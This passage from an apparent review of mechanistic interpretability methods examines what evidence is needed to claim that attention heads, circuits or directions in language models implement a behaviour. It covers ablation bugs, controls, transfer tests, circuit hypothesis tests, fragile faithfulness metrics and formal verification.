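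Checking that a patch is not unusually large doesn't help much. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the change along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations, so a patch can activate a dormant route without being unusually large. In the two-coordinate example, the diagonal patch moved the activation by 5.66, less than the full distance of 6.32, but had twice the effect. It is more informative to compare the patch's effect with the effect of patching the whole activation, though a larger effect doesn't prove there is a problem. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the whole patch, 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent. In the MLP, patching the direction and patching the whole activation had effects with opposite signs.

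## What must be shown before a component is said to implement a behaviour

The claim that an attention head implements a behaviour means that the head carries out a particular computation and that the model relies on the result. Ablation alone cannot establish this. If performance drops without the head, the head may do the computation, supply its input, or do something that almost every task needs. A mistake in the code could also mean that the drop came from ablating a different head.

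### Ablating the right head

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for GPT-2 Small and found that it ablated attention heads at the wrong step. An attention layer in this model places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, 64 numbers per head, and multiplies the combined vector by an output matrix. Each number in the result is a mixture of all 12 heads. The code zeroed a block of 64 numbers after this multiplication, when it should have done so before.

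Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a matrix that turns them into $(h_1 + 2h_2,\; 3h_1 + 4h_2)$. If both heads output 1, the layer outputs $(3, 7)$. Without the first head, it would output $(2, 4)$. Zeroing the first number of the layer's output gives $(0, 7)$ instead, which keeps part of the first head's contribution and deletes part of the second's.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. Each prompt had four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to produce the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the two versions' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects were entirely different. The faulty version still produces a plausible-looking ranking, so the mistake would not be apparent from the results alone. Huang's code therefore automatically checks that the intervention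 zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that removing it restores the original output.

### Metrics, held-out prompts and matched controls

Huang used the log probability of the right answer as the metric, which can change even when accuracy does not. Accuracy would have been a poor metric for this experiment. GPT-2 Small got 99.5 percent of the copying prompts right, so an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. It got none of the simple additions right, so accuracy could not fall on them.

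Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measured them again on 100 others. Separate prompts matter because the largest of 144 noisy measurements are likely to be overestimates. On the new prompts, ablating one of the five lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, equivalent to cutting the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers as the chosen five. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind matched the chosen five's average effect. The same-layer comparison is more demanding because four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where any damage can spread through the rest of the model.

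These controls needed no extra runs because Huang had already measured every head. But all the figures are averages over single-head ablations, so they don't show the effect of ablating all five heads at once.

The five heads failed a test of whether their effect was specific to copying. Ablating them also lowered the log probability of correct answers to the addition problems by about 0.273. The drops on the two tasks differed by 0.139, and about 8 percent of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large ($p = 0.078$). In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$). The heads chosen in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, passed the test. Huang concludes that the GPT-2 heads have a real effect on copying but no demonstrated role in it.

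Addition is a weak comparison because the model cannot add. A fall in the log probability of an answer the model never gives is little evidence of damage to a working ability. A task the model does well would be more informative.

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next, and the task is a standard example of this. Yet none of the five heads is among the induction heads that Wang and colleagues identified in the same model, which is another reason for caution. When a researcher ablates only one induction head, others may compensate, while heads in the first layers may have no such substitutes. If so, the largest ablation effects will not identify the heads that do the copying.

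### Moving a computation into another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads carry the computation that a prompt requests. The study separates four kinds of evidence:

1. **Necessity.** Ablating the head damages the behaviour.
2. **Decodability.** A probe can tell from the head's activation which computation the prompt requests.
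3. **Ablation reversal.** Restoring the head's own clean activation repairs the damage.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Moving the activation into a prompt that requests a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

Ablation reversal is weaker evidence than it may seem. Restoring the head's activation at every token would undo the ablation by definition, so the test can show only at which tokens the model depends on the head. Quirke restored activations at either the prompt tokens or the answer tokens.

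The heads came from a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One set of prompts asked the Qwen model for the time some number of hours before or after a given time. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these prompts and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. For the leading head, restoring the activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6 percent. The head therefore looked like a good candidate for carrying the instruction to add or subtract.

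Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts requested the same operation, so the change of operation cannot explain the effect. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer. Other candidate answers, including impossible ones, also became more likely, which suggests that the activation carried general content from its prompt. This is unsurprising because a head in the first layer can draw only on the embeddings of the prompt's tokens.

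An activation passed the transfer test only if moving it changed which answer the model preferred and had a larger effect than the controls. The main comparison includes eight heads or sets of heads that were needed mainly while the models processed the prompt, and none passed. In some cases moving the activation did almost nothing (a change of 0.001), and in one Llama head it lowered the log probability of the intended answer by 0.21. In others the controls had about as large an effect.

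Another of Quirke's cases shows that specificity can also depend on the metric. When the effect was measured in log probability, ablating Qwen's selected arithmetic heads hurt arithmetic far more than other tasks. But when Quirke counted exact answers, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by 10 on another kind of question.

### What the failed transfers leave open

The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type. Quirke also lacks complete confidence intervals for the head transfers. A failed transfer means little unless the method can detect a transferable state where one exists, so Quirke ran two positive controls.

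The first control used a function vector, an activation averaged over examples of a task that can make the model do that task. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task unspecified raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector never worked. The second control used three small transformers trained to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. One of them formed a compact state for the operation. Adding the difference between the two operations' average states switched its answer 94 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the best random direction. The other two formed no strong state for the operation, so they provided no test of the method.

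The experiments show that a head can have the first three properties without passing the fourth test. Neither control involves moving a head's output in a large model against an explicit instruction, so the experiments do not show that these models lack a transferable state.

Quirke also tested a direction in the residual stream, using problems such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. A probe easily distinguished plus from minus in Qwen, but adding the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 10.9 percent. In one of the two sets of trials, adding the direction hardly affected the model, so that half of the result is weaker.

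### Statistical tests for whole circuits

If a single head does only part of a computation, it is natural to test the whole circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes three strict tests of the idea that small subnetworks carry out a model's abilities.

The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other. If $s_C$ and $s_M$ are their scores on a random prompt, the requirement is

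$$\Big|\,P(s_C > s_M) - \tfrac12\,\Big| < \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit has to score higher on 40 to 60 percent of prompts. The test doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores 0.01 lower on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 higher on half the prompts and 3 lower on the rest passes.

The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining model's scores with the full model's. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the two sets of scores should be statistically independent.

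The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. It adds random paths to the circuit, removes edges from those paths and records how much the score changes. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than removing an edge from one of the random paths typically does.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformers compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
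| Induction in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the data did not rule out the property, and a pass is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a poor circuit would pass the first two tests, so the failures are more informative than the passes. Even a failure can have an uninteresting cause, such as GPT-2 Small's general preference for some names over others, which could survive the removal of the circuit and make the two sets of scores dependent.

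The GPT-2 circuits did better on two looser tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. Both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

Removing either circuit did more damage than removing equally many edges from the rest of the model. But corrupting the entire model with activations from a matched prompt did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead. It could happen if the components outside the circuit work against the right answer, since leaving them intact would push the output further from the original. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing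 a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### How the test changes the score

The faithfulness score also depends on such choices. Wang and colleagues' circuit originally scored 87 percent, but when *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the measurement with small changes to the method, some versions gave scores above 100 percent or below 0. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially, while ablating every token position instead of only those outside the circuit lowered it. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations.

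The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives $1.75/2.05$, or 85 percent. Dividing first gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent. On the real prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which avoids these extremes but hides how poorly the circuit matches the model on many individual prompts.

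The choice of ablation can also decide which circuit is correct. In one compiled transformer, which computes the proportion of x's so far, an edge from the input gives an attention head information about token positions. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation deletes the information, so the edge becomes essential. Three automatic search methods that used or approximated resampling had seemed to miss part of the circuit, but their results matched perfectly when compared with the circuit that is correct under resampling.

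A faithfulness score needs a stated task, because the ablation method changes what the circuit has to do. In the indirect object task, mean ablation tests only whether the circuit chooses the right name, while zero ablation also requires it to work out that a name should come next.

### Consistent, specific and unique

A faithful circuit may not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this by ablating the circuits for six tasks in five models and measuring every circuit's effect on every task. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

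| Circuit built from | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent across examples but not specific to a task. The reverse is true for circuits of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

The gap for heads and MLP layers could be small partly because of a floor effect. If removing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to chance, the gap is zero however different the circuits are. But the components that belong to only one of two circuits weren't specific to their task either, since ablating them usually hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. The exception was addition, where ablating them removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

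Reuse across tasks may also be a real property of the model rather than a failure of the search. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. These layers plausibly do general work, such as recalling knowledge or turning tokens into a usable form. A component doing such work would contribute to a task without being specific to it.

Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits for one task mean different mechanisms. They used another copying task and split the words into four bands by their frequency in the training data. For each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times on each band and three times on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits in total. Circuits from different bands differed slightly more than circuits from the same band, which looks like specialisation for rare or common words.

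But a circuit worked nearly as well on the other bands as on its own. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits averaged 86 percent accuracy on the other bands and 88 percent on their own. Only 21 to 27 percent of the edges in this model recurred in all three runs on the same band, yet circuits from different runs performed equally well. Removing any of the 75 circuits brought accuracy almost to zero, so each was necessary as a whole, even though another equally good circuit could have mostly different edges.

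One difference is not visible in the averages. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the rarer words were 92 percent accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words were only 72 percent accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

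Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms when a model had them. They trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to recall an answer memorised in training, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for recall. Circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different tasks. A circuit's accuracy fell from 99.9 percent on its own task to 58 percent on the other, where chance is about 50 percent. This is a stronger positive control than Quirke's because it applies the whole method to a model whose mechanisms are known to differ.

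Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component in a circuit, including edges that the search rejected, which makes the circuit look more complete than it is. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping these extra edges raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A circuit defined by its edges therefore needs a test that keeps only those edges.

### What formal guarantees add

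All these tests use a finite set of prompts and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used software that proves properties of neural networks. For a circuit $C$ of a network $G$, they required

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in a region around the test inputs.}$$

To check this, they joined the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input, and used the software to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. Their search removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

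On four image datasets, other circuits had been checked against the same limit only on sampled inputs, and had passed. Between 9.5 and 46.5 percent of these, depending on the dataset, stayed within the limit over the whole region. All the proven circuits did, by construction. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, with an average of 19.2 components compared with 16.5 on one dataset, but the search on that dataset took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

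A second guarantee covers a continuous range of replacement values, so it does not depend on a single choice of ablation. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found with zero or mean replacement satisfied this guarantee.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". Suppose a network computes $x_2$ by combining six nodes with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

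$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0.$$

The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ gives the right output, $x_2$, and removing any one node breaks it. But $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together, because $v_1$ alone is enough. Testing components one at a time, as in Shi and colleagues' minimality test, cannot detect this redundancy. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ also computes $x_2$, and no smaller part of it does, so even a circuit that cannot be reduced further need not be unique.

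The experiments used small image classifiers, and current verification software cannot handle the largest models. The guarantees also cover only agreement between a circuit and the model. Agreement alone does not explain how the model works, since the full network also agrees perfectly with itself.

### What each claim requires

The experiments suggest different standards for four claims that researchers make about components.

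| Claim | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The component is a candidate worth checking | A high gradient score, a large projection or an accurate probe | Whether changing it affects the output, and whether low-scoring components matter |
| It makes a causal contribution | A verified intervention, a metric with room to change, a larger effect than matched random components on new prompts, and a similar result with another suitable replacement value | What information it carries, and whether other tasks need it equally |
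| Its contribution is specific to the task | All of the above, plus a clearly smaller effect on other tasks that the model does well, confirmed in a repeat | What it computes |
| It implements a stated computation | A causal contribution, plus a prediction of how changing its content will change the answer in new prompts, a larger effect than controls with the same computation or the same answer, evidence that the model normally uses this route, and a positive control | Whether other components can do the same computation |

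The requirement about the normal route exists because patching along a trained direction can activate a dormant route. In the second claim, "matched" means, at a minimum, the same number of components of the same type, preferably from the same layers.

Wang and colleagues' work on the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small partly meets the last standard. Reversing only the position information in these heads made the model prefer the wrong name on average, as expected from their account. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance after ablation, because it tests what information the heads carry.

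A component can implement a behaviour without being specific to any one task. For example, a head that copies text may implement copying in many different tasks.

### Mechanisms spread over many components

The strictest standard could reject mechanisms that are real but distributed. Suppose ten heads carry the instruction to add or subtract. Each contributes +1 in an addition prompt and −1 in a subtraction prompt, and the model adds if the total is positive. Copying any one head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt changes the total from −10 to −8, so the model still subtracts and the head fails the transfer test. Copying six heads' activations together changes the total to +2, and the model adds.

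This weakens the conclusions from Quirke's failed transfers, particularly where moving a head did almost nothing. It helps less in the time-arithmetic case. In the ten-head example, moving one head between prompts with different operations shifts the total by 2, while moving it between prompts with the same operation shifts it by 0, but in Qwen the control had the larger effect. Comparing the size of the effect with the controls would therefore detect some distributed mechanisms that a test requiring a changed answer misses.

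If later layers respond only once most of the heads have changed, patching heads one at a time will find nothing, and researchers have to patch groups of heads together. But larger groups make success more likely and less informative, because patching every activation from one prompt into another would transfer the computation along with everything else. Researchers therefore need to compare each group with control groups of the same size, and a smaller group supports a more precise claim.

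Redundancy creates a similar problem for ablation. If two heads back each other up, a rule that requires each head to be necessary would exclude both, so the claim should be about the pair. A researcher who finds one of several interchangeable circuits can say that circuit is enough for the task, but not that it is the only mechanism.

Quirke leaves open whether MLPs, directions in the residual stream or other groups of heads carry the operation in these models.
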